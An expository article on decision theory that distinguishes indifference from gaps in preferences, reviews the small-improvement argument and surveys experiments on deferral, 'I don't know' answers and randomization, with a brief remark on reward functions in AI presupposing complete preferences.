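# Indifference and Incomplete Preferences over Unfamiliar Features of the World

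## What indifference is and what a gap in preferences is

Decision theory studies how a person with given aims should choose, based on their preferences. A person who prefers one option, or one whole state of the world, to another ranks it above the other. Often a person has no preference between two options, for one of two reasons. They may rank the options exactly equal, which is indifference. Or they may never have settled how the options compare, so that neither ranks above the other and the two are not ranked equal either. This is a gap in the person's preferences, and the two options are then incomparable for that person.

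Most people are indifferent between two tins of the same soup. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) gives a medical example of a gap in preferences. One treatment is expected to extend a patient's life by 20 years at 70 percent quality of life, and the other by 15 years at 90 percent. A hospital planner who multiplies years by quality gets 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, and so ranks the first higher. The patient may not accept any such exchange rate between length and quality of life, and may struggle to state a clear preference even knowing all the figures.

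People can also have gaps in their preferences where two states of the world differ in a way that nobody has thought about yet. In 1700, nobody had a view on who may read a person's genome. A villager of that time who expressed no preference between two societies that differed only in this way would hardly have been indifferent to genetic privacy, because the villager lacked the concepts needed to form a view.

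### Four cases from one relation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that it is more convenient to derive preference and indifference from one relation, weak preference, than to treat them as two separate basic notions. The notation x ≽ y means that a person ranks x at least as high as y, and the person's preference relation is the set of all pairs for which this holds. For any two options x and y, x ≽ y either holds or doesn't, and so does y ≽ x, which gives four possible combinations.

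| Is x ≽ y? | Is y ≽ x? | Relation between x and y |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The person strictly prefers x |
| No | Yes | The person strictly prefers y |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference |
| No | No | Gap |

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book on which patterns of preference are rational, uses these same definitions and illustrates the last row with a person who cannot compare having an apple with having an orange. Gustafsson notes that the last two rows are easy to confuse because both relations are symmetrical and in both the person prefers neither option. A person whose preferences obey the standard theory could replace every indifference with a gap without becoming any easier to exploit. To give the distinction practical content, Gustafsson stipulates that a gap remains after at least some slight worsening of one of the options, whereas any worsening ends an indifference.

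A common textbook convention starts with strict preference and defines indifference as the absence of strict preference in either direction, so any gap in preferences counts as indifference by definition. Karni and Vierø also start with strict preference, but they allow for gaps by defining "at least as good" differently. For them, x is at least as good as y if everything the person strictly prefers to x, they also strictly prefer to y. The person is indifferent between x and y when each is at least as good as the other in this sense, and any remaining pair without a strict preference is noncomparable.

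### Completeness and transitivity

Standard decision theory makes two assumptions about the relation ≽. Completeness means that for every pair of options x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. It rules out the last row of the table. Transitivity means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ w, then x ≽ w. Neither assumption implies the other, so a person's preferences can have many gaps and still be transitive.

Indifference is also transitive, so if x ties with y and y ties with w, then x ties with w. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a well-known difficulty with this. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker might call each neighbouring pair equally good, yet clearly prefer the first cup to the last. One lesson is that strict indifference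 requires exact equality in the ranking, which is more than an inability to notice a difference.

Doubts about completeness are as old as modern utility theory. Karni and Vierø open with a remark by its founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who thought it conceivable, and perhaps more realistic, that a person could neither say which of two alternatives was better nor call them equally desirable. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, went further and called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms. He considered it inaccurate as a description of real life and, unlike the others, hard to accept even as an ideal. Everyday choice often does not need it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who prefers one of five objects to the other four can choose well without ranking those four. Gustafsson, by contrast,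 defends completeness as a requirement of rationality, using an argument about sequences of trades.

Gaps also differ in whether they can close. Sometimes a person's other values already imply a ranking, and more information or reflection would bring it out. Sometimes reflection could lead to several different rankings, and nothing in the person's present attitudes determines which. Other gaps may never close because the person has no common basis for comparing the two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. All of these gaps fit the last row of the table, so the definition of a gap leaves open whether asking the person to think again would help.

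### Why a single utility function cannot express a gap

A utility function assigns one number, u(x), to each option x. It represents a person's preferences if x ≽ y holds exactly when u(x) is at least as large as u(y). At this stage the numbers don't measure pleasure or strength of preference, and any other numbers in the same order would represent the same preferences.

If a utility function represents the person's preferences, those preferences must be complete, meaning that at least one of x ≽ y and y ≽ x holds for every pair. This is because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. The preferences must also be transitive, because the ordering of real numbers is transitive. A relation that lacks either property therefore has no utility function.

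Suppose a person has a gap between x and y, and someone assigns utilities u(x) and u(y) to the two options. If one number is larger, the function represents a preference that the person does not have. If the numbers are equal, the function represents indifference, so it ranks any option with a utility even slightly above u(x) over y, whether or not the person does.

### An example with one unfamiliar feature

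A small model makes the difference easy to compute. Let a state of the world be a pair (h, z). The number h stands for ordinary welfare, meaning everything people already know they care about. The number z runs from 0 to 10 and measures a feature for which people have no word. The value of a state is

h + kz,

where k is the amount of ordinary welfare that one unit of z is worth. A positive k makes z a good thing, and a negative k makes it a bad one. A person who is indifferent to z has k = 0. This is a definite view: no amount of z, in either direction, is worth any welfare at all.

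The states A = (10, 0) and B = (10, 10) have the same ordinary welfare, but z is at opposite ends of its scale. With k = 0 both states have value 10, so the person is indifferent between them. The state B+ = (10.1, 10) is B with a little more welfare. Its value is 10.1, so the indifferent person prefers B+ to A.

A person who has never settled whether z matters has no particular k. This person can be modeled with a set of utility functions, one for every k from −1 to 1, instead of a single function. The person prefers one state to another only if at least one function in the set ranks the first state higher and none ranks it lower. If all the functions rank the two states equal, the person is indifferent. If one function ranks the first state higher and another ranks the second higher, the person's preferences have a gap.

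This idea is standard. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) uses it for choices between lotteries and credits it to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004). A person weakly prefers one lottery to another if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set, and reserves judgment if two functions rank the lotteries in opposite orders. If the set has only one member, this is ordinary expected utility theory. Indifference to z is that special case, with k = 0 as the only member.

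Here are the values of the states under three of the functions.

| State | k = −1 | k = 0 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B = (10, 10) | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| B+ = (10.1, 10) | 0.1 | 10.1 | 20.1 |
| (20, 10) | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Some functions rank B far above A and others rank it far below, so A and B are incomparable. The extra 0.1 of welfare in B+ barely changes this. The value of B+ is 10.1 + 10k, which is less than 10 whenever k is below −0.01, so nearly half of the functions still rank B+ below A. The person prefers B+ to B, since the two states have the same z and B+ has more welfare, but has no preference between B+ and A. Karni and Vierø's definition also rules out a tie between A and B, because the person prefers B+ to B but does not prefer it to A.

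The gap closes once the second state's welfare, h, reaches 20. The least favourable function, with k = −1, gives the state (h, 10) a value of h − 10, which equals A's value of 10 when h = 20. All the other functions rank (20, 10) above A, so the person prefers it. Karni and Vierø use a slightly stricter rule, which requires every function to rank the preferred option strictly higher. On their rule, the tie at k = −1 means that the person prefers the second state only when h is above 20. The two rules differ only at such boundary points.

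In the other direction, the person prefers A to (h, 10) once h falls to 0. The person does not rank the two options for any h between 0 and 20, while the indifferent person is indifferent only at h = 10. Karni and Vierø similarly measure the incompleteness of a person's attitude to a gamble. They take the smallest sure payment above which the person always prefers the money and subtract the largest sure payment below which the person always prefers the gamble.

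In this model, the person prefers one state to another exactly when its ordinary welfare is higher by at least the size of the difference in z, whether z is higher or lower. The limits of −1 and 1 on k were chosen for the example. If k were between −0.1 and 0.1, the gap between A and (h, 10) would close at h = 11. If k were between 0 and 1, there would be no gap between A and B. The person would be sure that z is not bad, so no function would rank B lower, and the person would prefer B. When two states have equal welfare, then, there is a gap only if the person has not settled whether z is good or bad.

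Treating the set as a kind of uncertainty and averaging over it would require weights, which the set model does not include. If every k from −1 to 1 gets equal weight, the average k is 0 and the average value of any state is just h. That gives the indifferent person's ranking, with B+ above A, so averaging turns the gap into a tie. But a person who has never thought about z has no reason to regard positive and negative values of k as equally likely, and need not accept that they cancel.

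Preferences can be transitive without being complete. If no function ranks x below y, and none ranks y below w, then none ranks x below w. Indifference is also transitive, but incomparability is not. B+ is incomparable with A, and A with B, yet the person prefers B+ to B.

Some utility functions respect an incomplete ranking in one direction only. Whenever the person prefers x to y, u(x) is larger than u(y), but u(x) may also be larger when the person does not prefer x to y. The function h, which gives z no weight, has this property. The person with the gap prefers one option to another only when it has more ordinary welfare, so h agrees with all of that person's preferences, but it adds others, such as B+ over A. Every function with k strictly between −1 and 1 also has this property, and each adds different preferences. The person's preferences are exactly those on which all these functions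 agree. Aumann showed that an incomplete ranking can be recovered in this way under fairly wide conditions.

A machine that searches for the best state usually maximizes a single reward function, the score that defines its objective. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that such a function presupposes completeness. If the function is h, the machine will move the world from A to B+, taking z from one end of its scale to the other for a gain of 0.1 in welfare. The indifferent person prefers this change, but the person with the gap has never endorsed it. The mistake may not show up in the data either, because the people who supply preference data for AI systems usually have to pick one of two answers and cannot say that they are unable to compare them, as Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) note in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean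 Utilities*.

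## How to tell a gap from indifference

Indifferent and undecided people both answer "neither" when asked which of two options they prefer. A slight improvement to one option ends indifference but can leave a gap, as the example with the unfamiliar feature z showed. Philosophers have used this difference to argue that gaps exist, and economists have looked for it in people's choices.

### The small-improvement argument

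Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* credits Ronald de Sousa with first presenting the small improvement argument in 1974, although Leonard Savage had the idea of slightly improving one of two apparently equal options twenty years earlier. De Sousa described a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. If the two were equal for her, she would prefer $1,500 to her virtue as much as she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. But she has no preference between her virtue and $1,500 either. De Sousa concluded that the alternatives are incomparable. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated the same pattern as the mark of incommensurable options.

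Ruth Chang's example from 2002 is about two careers, one as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher. The details of each make it as plausible as possible that neither is the better career. Now add $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. Chang doubts that the improved legal career must therefore be better than the philosophical one. Let A be the legal career, A+ the same career with the extra $1,000, and B the philosophical career. The argument has four premises:

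1. The person prefers neither A to B nor B to A.
2. The person prefers A+ to A.
3. The person does not prefer A+ to B.
4. Anyone who prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B prefers A+ to B.

If the person were indifferent between A and B, then by premises 2 and 4 they would prefer A+ to B, which contradicts premise 3. So they are not indifferent, and since by premise 1 they don't prefer either, the only remaining possibility is a gap.

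The first three premises describe one person's preferences, which many people who have agonized over a career will recognize. Premise 4 is a general principle about how preference carries across indifference, and Raleigh points out that the argument's defenders have said very little to support it.

### Does preference carry across a tie?

Premise 4 follows from transitivity. A person who is indifferent between A and B ranks each at least as high as the other. Since they rank A+ at least as high as A, they rank A+ at least as high as B. If they also ranked B at least as high as A+, they would have to rank A at least as high as A+, which contradicts premise 2. So they strictly prefer A+ to B.

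Some versions of the argument do not mention transitivity. Chang's 2017 version uses the principle that if two things are equally good, one can always replace the other in a comparison. Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter wrote "x = y" and then replaced x with y, as one may do with two names for the same number. Raleigh replies that their equals sign means indifference, and indifference between two different things is not identity. Replacing x with y is therefore a substantive assumption, and premise 4 follows from it.

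Raleigh's main objection is that someone convinced that preferences are complete can accept premises 1 to 3 and reject premise 4. On this view, the person with these preferences prefers neither A nor B, so by completeness they are indifferent. They also prefer A+ to A but not to B, so premise 4 is false, and transitivity with it. The first three premises, transitivity and completeness cannot all hold, and the small-improvement argument gives no reason to drop one of them rather than another. Choosing between them takes separate arguments, and Raleigh finds the existing ones inconclusive. Some philosophers defend transitivity by arguing that people who violate it will accept a series of trades that leaves them poorer. Critics answer that a person who foresees this can refuse to trade. Raleigh's own "weak intuitions" favour keeping transitivity.

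This dispute matters less than it may seem, at least for anyone deciding how to treat another person's lack of preference. Both sides accept premise 3, that the person does not prefer A+ to B. A theorist who keeps completeness and gives up transitivity will call the relation between A and B "indifference", but can no longer infer from it that the person prefers an improved A to B. A utility function also cannot represent such intransitive preferences.

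Ordinary speakers seem to use "equal" in this looser way. Raleigh reports that when Messerli and Reuter gave people hard cases of this kind, the results suggested that a significant majority would violate transitivity. Calling two options equally good therefore does not establish a tie, because the person may still fail the small-improvement test.

### Improvements too small to notice

Premises 1 to 3 could also hold because the person cannot detect small differences, even though nothing is missing from their ranking. Suppose someone wants as much flour as possible and judges bags by hand, noticing a difference only when it is more than 50 grams. Bag A weighs 1,000 grams, bag B 1,040 and bag A+ 1,080. The person prefers A+ to A because they can feel the 80-gram difference. They have no preference between A and B, or between B and A+, because each of those differences is only 40 grams. All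 three premises hold, yet the person has a complete ranking of weights and could rank the bags with a kitchen scale.

In 1956, the psychologist Duncan Luce introduced a model of people who don't notice small differences, and mathematicians call the resulting ranking a semiorder. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, state the model with a utility function U and a threshold δ (delta) that a difference in utility must exceed to be noticed. The person prefers x to y only if U(x) − U(y) is greater than δ. If δ is zero, the model reduces to an ordinary complete ranking.

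This explanation can account for one small improvement but not for several. Suppose the person has no preference between A and B, so U(A) is at most δ below U(B). If A+ is noticeably better than A, then U(A+) is more than δ above U(A), and therefore above U(B). If A++ is noticeably better than A+, then U(A++) is more than δ above U(B), so the person must prefer A++ to B. In the flour example, any bag noticeably heavier than A+ weighs more than 1,130 grams, which is at least 90 grams more than B.

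So the test is to improve one option twice, each time by enough for the person to notice the change. If the person still has no preference between the twice-improved option and B, a single threshold cannot be the reason. If a single threshold explained her case, de Sousa's woman would have to prefer $2,000 to her virtue, provided that she clearly prefers $2,000 to $1,500 and $1,500 to $1,000. In the earlier example, by contrast, the gap persists through many noticeable improvements, as ordinary welfare rises from 10 to nearly 20.

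The reply works only if the same threshold applies to every comparison. It is much easier to see that one legal career pays $1,000 more than another than to weigh law against philosophy. A person might rank the two careers exactly but have such a blurred view of that ranking that ten raises in a row would not settle the choice. Donald Regan argued in 1989 that a rational person should say in every hard case that they are uncertain which relation holds, not that none does. Christopher Gowans later took a similar line. If repeated improvements fail to settle the choice, that rules out a tie and a fixed limit of perception, but it leaves open whether the person has a ranking they cannot make out or no ranking at all.

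### What choices from several menus can show

Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. A single choice shows little, because someone who becomes a lawyer may prefer that career, may have picked it at random from two they liked equally, or may have had a gap and still needed a job. We learn more from knowing which options the person would be willing to take from each of several menus, or sets of available options. Suppose a person is willing to take any option unless the menu contains something they prefer to it. Their choices among the three careers are then as follows.

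| Menu | Acceptable if A and B tie | Acceptable if there is a gap |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A or B | A or B |
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A+, B | A+ | A+ or B |
| A, A+, B | A+ | A+ or B |

The usual consistency condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If two menus both contain x and y, and a person would accept x from the first and y from the second, the axiom requires that they would also accept x from the second. The choices in the middle column satisfy this condition, but those in the right-hand column violate it. There, the person would accept A from the first menu, which also contains B, and B from the last menu, so the axiom requires that they would accept A from the last menu too. But they reject A because A+ is available.

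Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, weakened the axiom so that a person with gaps can satisfy it. Their version requires x to be acceptable from a menu only if the person has taken x when each of the menu's acceptable options, not just one of them, was available. In the last row the acceptable options are A+ and B. The person has taken A when B was available but never when A+ was, so the weaker axiom does not require them to accept A.

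We can tell when two options tie even if the ranking has gaps. As Ok and Tserenjigmid explain, two options tie only if the person prefers the same things to both, as in Karni and Vierø's definition, and also prefers both to the same things. In the right-hand column, A and B fail this condition because the person prefers A+ to A but not to B. A+ and B fail it because the person prefers A+ to A but does not prefer B to A. Both pairs are therefore gaps. The gap between A and B shows up in choices as a reversal, in which the person is willing to choose A from one menu containing B but passes over A for B in another.

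Ok and Tserenjigmid extend the method to people who choose differently on different occasions. One of their examples has the same structure as the careers example. A person picks x half the time against y and half the time against z, but always picks y over z. If this person randomized only between tied options, x would tie with both y and z, so y and z would have to tie too. It is more reasonable to conclude that the person cannot compare x with either. The test is crude because it uses only whether a person ever picks an option, not how often. Someone who picks x over y 99 times in 100 counts as having no strict preference, although occasional mistakes would explain the data better. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat their conditions as necessary but not sufficient for indifference or indecision.

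Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, points out that if someone's choices fit the Eliaz and Ok method, replacing every tie in their ranking with a gap would leave those choices unchanged. The method lets a person choose any option that no available option beats, and replacing a tie with a gap doesn't change which options are beaten. It treats two options as tied when no third option separates them, but an option that would separate them may be missing from the menus. Such choices can therefore provide evidence of a gap, but the only evidence they can provide of a tie is that nobody has yet found an improvement that exposes a gap. The share of rankings with both a tie and a gap that meet Eliaz and Ok's condition also depends on the number of options. By Gerasimou's count, none do with three options, 54 of 85 do with four, and 83 percent do with seven.

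Wang objects more generally that choice data alone cannot separate incommensurability from equality or from uncertainty. Gerasimou's result supports the claim about equality. Uncertainty is at least as hard to exclude. Someone who thinks philosophy is as likely to be slightly better than law as slightly worse, and who acts on the average, will take the extra $1,000 just as an indifferent person would, but an uncertain person who keeps hesitating will choose as if there were a gap.

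Gerasimou proposes telling a gap from a tie by letting people decline to choose. Suppose that a person takes an option only if they rank it at least as high as everything else on the menu, and otherwise postpones the decision. Offered A and B, a person who ranks them equally will take either one, while a person who cannot compare them will postpone. The two cases are then distinguishable in principle, provided that people do postpone when they cannot compare.

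### Paying to postpone a choice

If postponing costs a little money, an indifferent person has no reason to do it, because they could take either option now and keep the money. The fee works like the small improvement in the philosophical argument. It makes choosing now slightly better than postponing, which is enough to break a tie but may not be enough to resolve a gap.

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) tested this principle in two experiments with real headsets. In one treatment participants had to choose, and in the other they could pay a small cost to defer. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) later reported that 35 percent of participants deferred. Choices were generally more consistent when people were free to defer than when they were forced to choose. The standard model explained the free-choice behaviour less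 well than a model in which people with gaps in their preferences choose only when one option is at least as good as all the others. Participants who deferred at some point also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness.

Gerasimou also let participants select several options at once, so that they could report ties. The experiment, at the University of St Andrews, had 282 participants, or 273 after excluding those who always deferred or always selected everything. They saw 50 menus, each with two, three or four pairs of gift cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop and restaurants near the university. Every pair was worth £20. Half the participants had to select at least one pair from each menu, while the others could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

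At the end, the computer picked one of the 50 menus at random, and the participant received a pair from it and some cash. A participant who had selected some of the pairs and now chose one of those received the full £2.40. Someone who had deferred could choose now and received £2.10. Someone who switched to a pair they had rejected received £1.20. Someone who had selected every pair on the menu received a random one and the full £2.40, which suits an indifferent person.

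In the free-choice group, 69 of 135 participants deferred at least once, and deferrals made up 7.4 percent of all decisions. The average time to defer rose from about 6 seconds for menus of two pairs to about 13 seconds for menus of four, so people were probably not deferring just to finish early. Participants who could not defer selected the whole menu in 8.5 percent of decisions, compared with 6.9 percent for those who could. Some of them may have done so because they couldn't decide.

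Gerasimou calculated how many of a person's 50 decisions would have to change to fit a given model perfectly, counting a partly correct selection as part of a mistake. A model counted as explaining a participant if the total was at most 5. For simulated people who chose at random, the total was never below about 14. In the final version of the study, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2026), about 55 percent of participants were explained by one of three models. The standard model, with complete preferences, fitted 33 percent of participants best, and the two models with gaps fitted 22 percent best.

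The share of participants with gaps depended heavily on whether they could decline to choose. A model with gaps fitted best for 16 of 138 participants (about 12 percent) in the forced-choice group and 44 of 135 (about a third) in the free-choice group. Of the 37 people in the free-choice group closest to the model in which gaps lead to deferral, 30 had both gaps and ties among the same six pairs of cards. This is the most direct laboratory evidence that individuals have both and treat them differently.

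The exact shares are uncertain. Gerasimou ran the free-choice sessions in 2019 and the forced-choice ones in 2020 and 2021, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Many of the classifications were also unstable. When Gerasimou analysed the first and last 25 decisions separately, only 15 of the 74 classified participants in the free-choice group fitted the same model in both halves and overall. Seventeen went from a model with gaps to the standard one, and eight went the other way. Some people may have settled their preferences as they went along, as one would expect if gaps can close with experience, but with only 25 decisions in each half, chance may also have played a part.

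Deferral has other explanations too. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer (2006) combined it with a range measure, asking which sure payments people would accept in place of a gamble while also allowing them to postpone. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) object in *Difficult Decisions* that in any design spread over time, people may postpone because their tastes are changing, they like to keep their options open or they hope to learn more. An indifferent person might pay a few pence to postpone for any of these reasons.

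### Asking people whether they can compare

The simplest approach is to include "I don't know" as an answer and see who chooses it, but it is hard to tie payment to that answer. Experimenters normally carry out one of a participant's choices so that the answers matter, but there is no choice to carry out when someone says they cannot compare the options. If the experimenter then picks at random, people who enjoy gambling will also say "I don't know".

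Nielsen and Rigotti dealt with this by telling participants that an algorithm would learn from their answers and select a gamble in a question they would never see. The algorithm would ignore any question they answered with "I don't know". The 501 participants, recruited online, compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb three days later. One gamble, for example, paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was, and another paid $14 or $2. For each of 50 pairs, participants could rank the first gamble higher, rank the second higher, rank them exactly the same, or say they did not know how they ranked them. They also went through the same pairs with only the first two answers available.

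Of the 501 participants, 195 (39 percent) said at least once that they did not know. Participants gave this answer in 2 to 3 percent of all comparisons, and those who gave it at least once did so in about 7 percent of theirs. Many people therefore have gaps in their preferences between simple sums of money, but only in a small share of comparisons.

Several results suggest that participants meant different things by "exactly the same" and "I don't know". When the two gambles were identical, more than 90 percent said they ranked them the same. Ties tended to involve similar gambles, and gaps dissimilar ones. With the $9 or $11 gamble as the reference, the average distance in payoffs was 2.6 for ties and 6.4 for gaps. With the $14 or $2 gamble, it was 3.3 and 9.6. When asked afterwards why they had used "I don't know", 77 percent said they had not known which gamble they preferred.

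Participants reported ties about twice as often as gaps, though. If a tie requires exact equality, ties should be rarer than gaps, as Nielsen and Rigotti note. Some people probably say "exactly the same" when they mean "about the same", or when they see no reason to favour either option.

In a further treatment with 200 new participants, symbols replaced some payoffs and stood for unknown amounts between $0 and $20. When the choice was between a gamble paying $14 or x and one paying $8 or x, so that the unknown amounts cancelled out, 94 percent had a strict preference. When one gamble paid $14 or x and the other $14 or y, 36 percent said that they did not know how they ranked them, but 51 percent ranked them exactly the same. With deliberately complicated formulas in place of the payoffs, about half said that they did not know. In this treatment, 76 percent said that they did not know at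 least once. Nielsen and Rigotti therefore regard 39 percent as a lower bound for more complex choices.

Among participants who were unsure of the probability of a verb, 42 percent reported a gap, compared with 36 percent of those who were sure. In another treatment, participants knew the exact probabilities, and 37 percent still reported a gap. So ignorance about the word of the day was not the main cause of the gaps. Most participants who reported one had not settled how much risk they were willing to take for how much money.

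The forced version of the questions shows how people can fail to notice gaps in their preferences. When participants had reported a strict preference in the version with four answers, they picked the other gamble in 15 percent of the forced choices. These reversals were most frequent on the questions where other participants most often said that they did not know. If every reversal reflects an unrecognized gap, people have gaps in about 16 percent of comparisons, but some reversals are surely mistakes or changes of mind. Violations of transitivity were also more common in forced choices (4.1 percent) than among freely reported strict preferences (1.9 percent).

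Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that their payment method lets a participant's answers affect which gambles they might receive, so a sufficiently suspicious or clever participant could gain by misreporting. Halevy and colleagues add that the algorithm cannot detect when someone would rather have a random draw than either gamble. In response to the first worry, Nielsen and Rigotti cite their survey, in which fewer than 1 percent of the people who never used "I don't know" said they distrusted the algorithm.

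Nielsen and Rigotti review earlier studies that asked in other ways and found very different figures. In two experiments from the 1980s, where "I do not know" meant that the experimenter would choose, about 10 percent of participants were undecided. In a 2015 study, 87 percent said they were unsure at least once in a list of choices between a gamble and increasing sure payments. Experiments that let people leave the decision to a random device tend to find higher rates than those that let them defer it. The 39 percent figure therefore reflects one way of asking about one set of gambles, not a general rate of incomplete preferences.

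### Letting chance decide

A person who asks for a coin toss may be unable to compare the options, but they may also be indifferent or hedging. Halevy and colleagues distinguish these three sources of deliberate randomization. As an example of hedging, suppose that someone must bet on which of two shapes is larger and dislikes not knowing the odds. If they toss a fair coin to decide which shape to bet on, they win with probability one half, whichever shape is larger. They may strictly prefer the coin toss to either bet, even though their preferences are complete.

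The experiment was designed to separate hedging from gaps. Participants looked at two shapes and could bet on the left one, bet on the right one, or set the odds of a random draw between the two bets. For each bet, they also reported the winning probability that would make an ordinary lottery worth as much to them, as a single number or a range. If the lottery that came up had a winning probability inside their range, they got either the lottery or the bet at random.

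Complete preferences limit the answers a person can give. A person who follows standard expected utility theory gives two single numbers that add up to 1, and randomizes between the bets only if both are 0.5. In a well-known model of people who dislike unknown odds, the two numbers may add up to less than 1, but they are still single numbers. Someone who reports a range of 0.45 to 0.55 for both bets and asks for an even random draw between them fits neither model. Halevy and colleagues prove that such answers are also inconsistent with much more general models of complete preferences.

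They found that many answers fit expected utility theory. Those that did not were almost always inconsistent with the common models of hedging too, and often with the very general class. Many participants gave answers outside that class in some rounds but not in others. Participants tended to spend more time on rounds in which they reported a range, which makes carelessness an unlikely explanation. The method attributes answers to gaps only when no broad model of complete preferences can explain them, so it will miss some gaps but should seldom find one where none exists.

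Everyone in the experiment wanted more money, so participants could be unsure only about which shape was larger. Their gaps therefore came from beliefs about a fact, and measuring the shapes could close them. The gaps Nielsen and Rigotti found came mostly from tastes, and are closer to those of a person who has never settled what z is worth.

### From familiar goods to unfamiliar features

All these experiments used money, gift cards or headsets. Participants knew what each of these was for, so none of the experiments tested a feature for which people have no concept. They show that people have gaps, that the same people can also have ties, and that some ways of asking can tell the two apart. They do not measure how common gaps are for unfamiliar features. Nielsen and Rigotti's results suggest that gaps would be more common there than for simple gambles, since people reported more of them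 when the options were further apart or harder to understand. But participants could report only the gaps they recognized, and Nielsen and Rigotti suspect that people are aware of only a fraction of their gaps.

The comparison between $14 or x and $14 or y comes closest to a comparison involving an unfamiliar feature, because participants knew nothing that favoured either gamble. Half of them called the gambles exactly the same. That answer makes sense for money, since any extra dollar is good and nothing suggests that x is larger than y. But with an unfamiliar feature, people don't know whether more of it is good or bad, and they may answer "the same" only because they have no reason to say anything else.

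The small-improvement test also requires the person to know every way in which the improved state differs from the original alternative. Suppose an interviewer describes the states A = (10, 0) and B+ = (10.1, 10) to someone who has no word for z, and mentions only the ordinary welfare in each. The person will choose B+, as an indifferent person would, and the interviewer will mistake a gap for indifference. The interviewer can avoid this by explaining z first, but the person will then have begun to form a view of z and may no longer have the gap.

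## Why people may have no view about an unfamiliar feature

A person who ranks neither of two states above the other may be missing facts about how the states differ. They may already care about the difference without being able to say so. They may never have thought about it. Or they may have thought hard about it and concluded that no ranking exists. The following tests help tell these cases apart.

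| Why there is no preference | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | A buyer doesn't know whether a house has lead pipes | Supply the facts. A preference should appear. |
| A settled value the person cannot report | A drinker picks the same wine in every blind tasting but can't say what they like about it | Offer the choice in several different ways. The answers should agree. |
| No attitude, because the feature never occurred to them | The villager of 1700 and the privacy of genomes | Explain the feature to similar people in different ways. Their views may depend on the explanation. |
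| A considered verdict that no ranking exists | A student in wartime France who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother | Supply the facts and time to reflect. There should still be no preference, even after a small improvement to one option. |

The student in the last row went to Jean-Paul Sartre for advice. Wang points out that he could know exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him, and still find the choice hard. The buyer, by contrast, needs only a plumber's report, because they already know that lead is bad for them.

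### Uncertainty and indifference

A person may also be unsure how much a feature is worth. In the running example, where a state is worth h + kz, suppose someone thinks the true value of k is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. If they are risk-neutral, they rank options by their average value. Since k averages 0, they rank states by h alone, as the indifferent person does, and choose B+ = (10.1, 10) over A = (10, 0).

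The unsure person thinks there is a 49.5 percent chance that B+ is worse than A, possibly by almost 10 units, while the indifferent person is certain that B+ is better.

The unsure person and the indifferent person act differently only if the unsure person can learn something about k before choosing. The unsure person will keep A if they find out that k is below −0.01, so they have a reason to investigate first. The indifferent person has already settled that k is 0, so nothing they could learn about z would change their choice.

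The match between the two also depends on k averaging 0, or very close to it, and on risk neutrality. If k averaged −0.02, the unsure person would value B+ at 9.9 and keep A. Someone who dislikes risk might keep A even if k averaged 0.

### Views that people form when asked

The wine drinker's choices agree from one tasting to the next, which suggests a settled taste. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether people's valuations of ordinary goods are similarly settled. They showed 55 business students six products, including computer accessories, wine and chocolates, and asked the students whether they would buy each one at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that their answers might commit them to buying a product.

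The price students would pay for a cordless keyboard depended on an essentially random number that should not have affected what it was worth to them. The fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. More than 95 percent of the students still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. They agreed on which product was better but had no firm idea of what either was worth in dollars. Ariely and colleagues call this combination of arbitrary starting points and orderly comparisons "coherent arbitrariness".

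Unfamiliarity with the product was not the whole explanation. In another experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant sound through headphones. The experimenters asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Participants then named the smallest payments they would accept for sounds lasting 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents. Both groups wanted more money for longer sounds, and the gap between the groups did not shrink over nine rounds. When participants bid against each other in an auction, the average payment per sound was 8 cents in the group with a starting price of 10 cents and 59 cents in the group with a starting price of $1.

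Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, such as $5 to $30 for a bottle of wine. They will buy below the range and refuse above it. Within the range, almost anything can determine their decision, but they then remember the answer and make later answers consistent with it. This range resembles the gap in the running example, where the person has no preference between A and (h, 10) for any h between 0 and 20. If the suggestion is right, an observer who sees only the later answers will find orderly preferences and may assume they existed before the first question.

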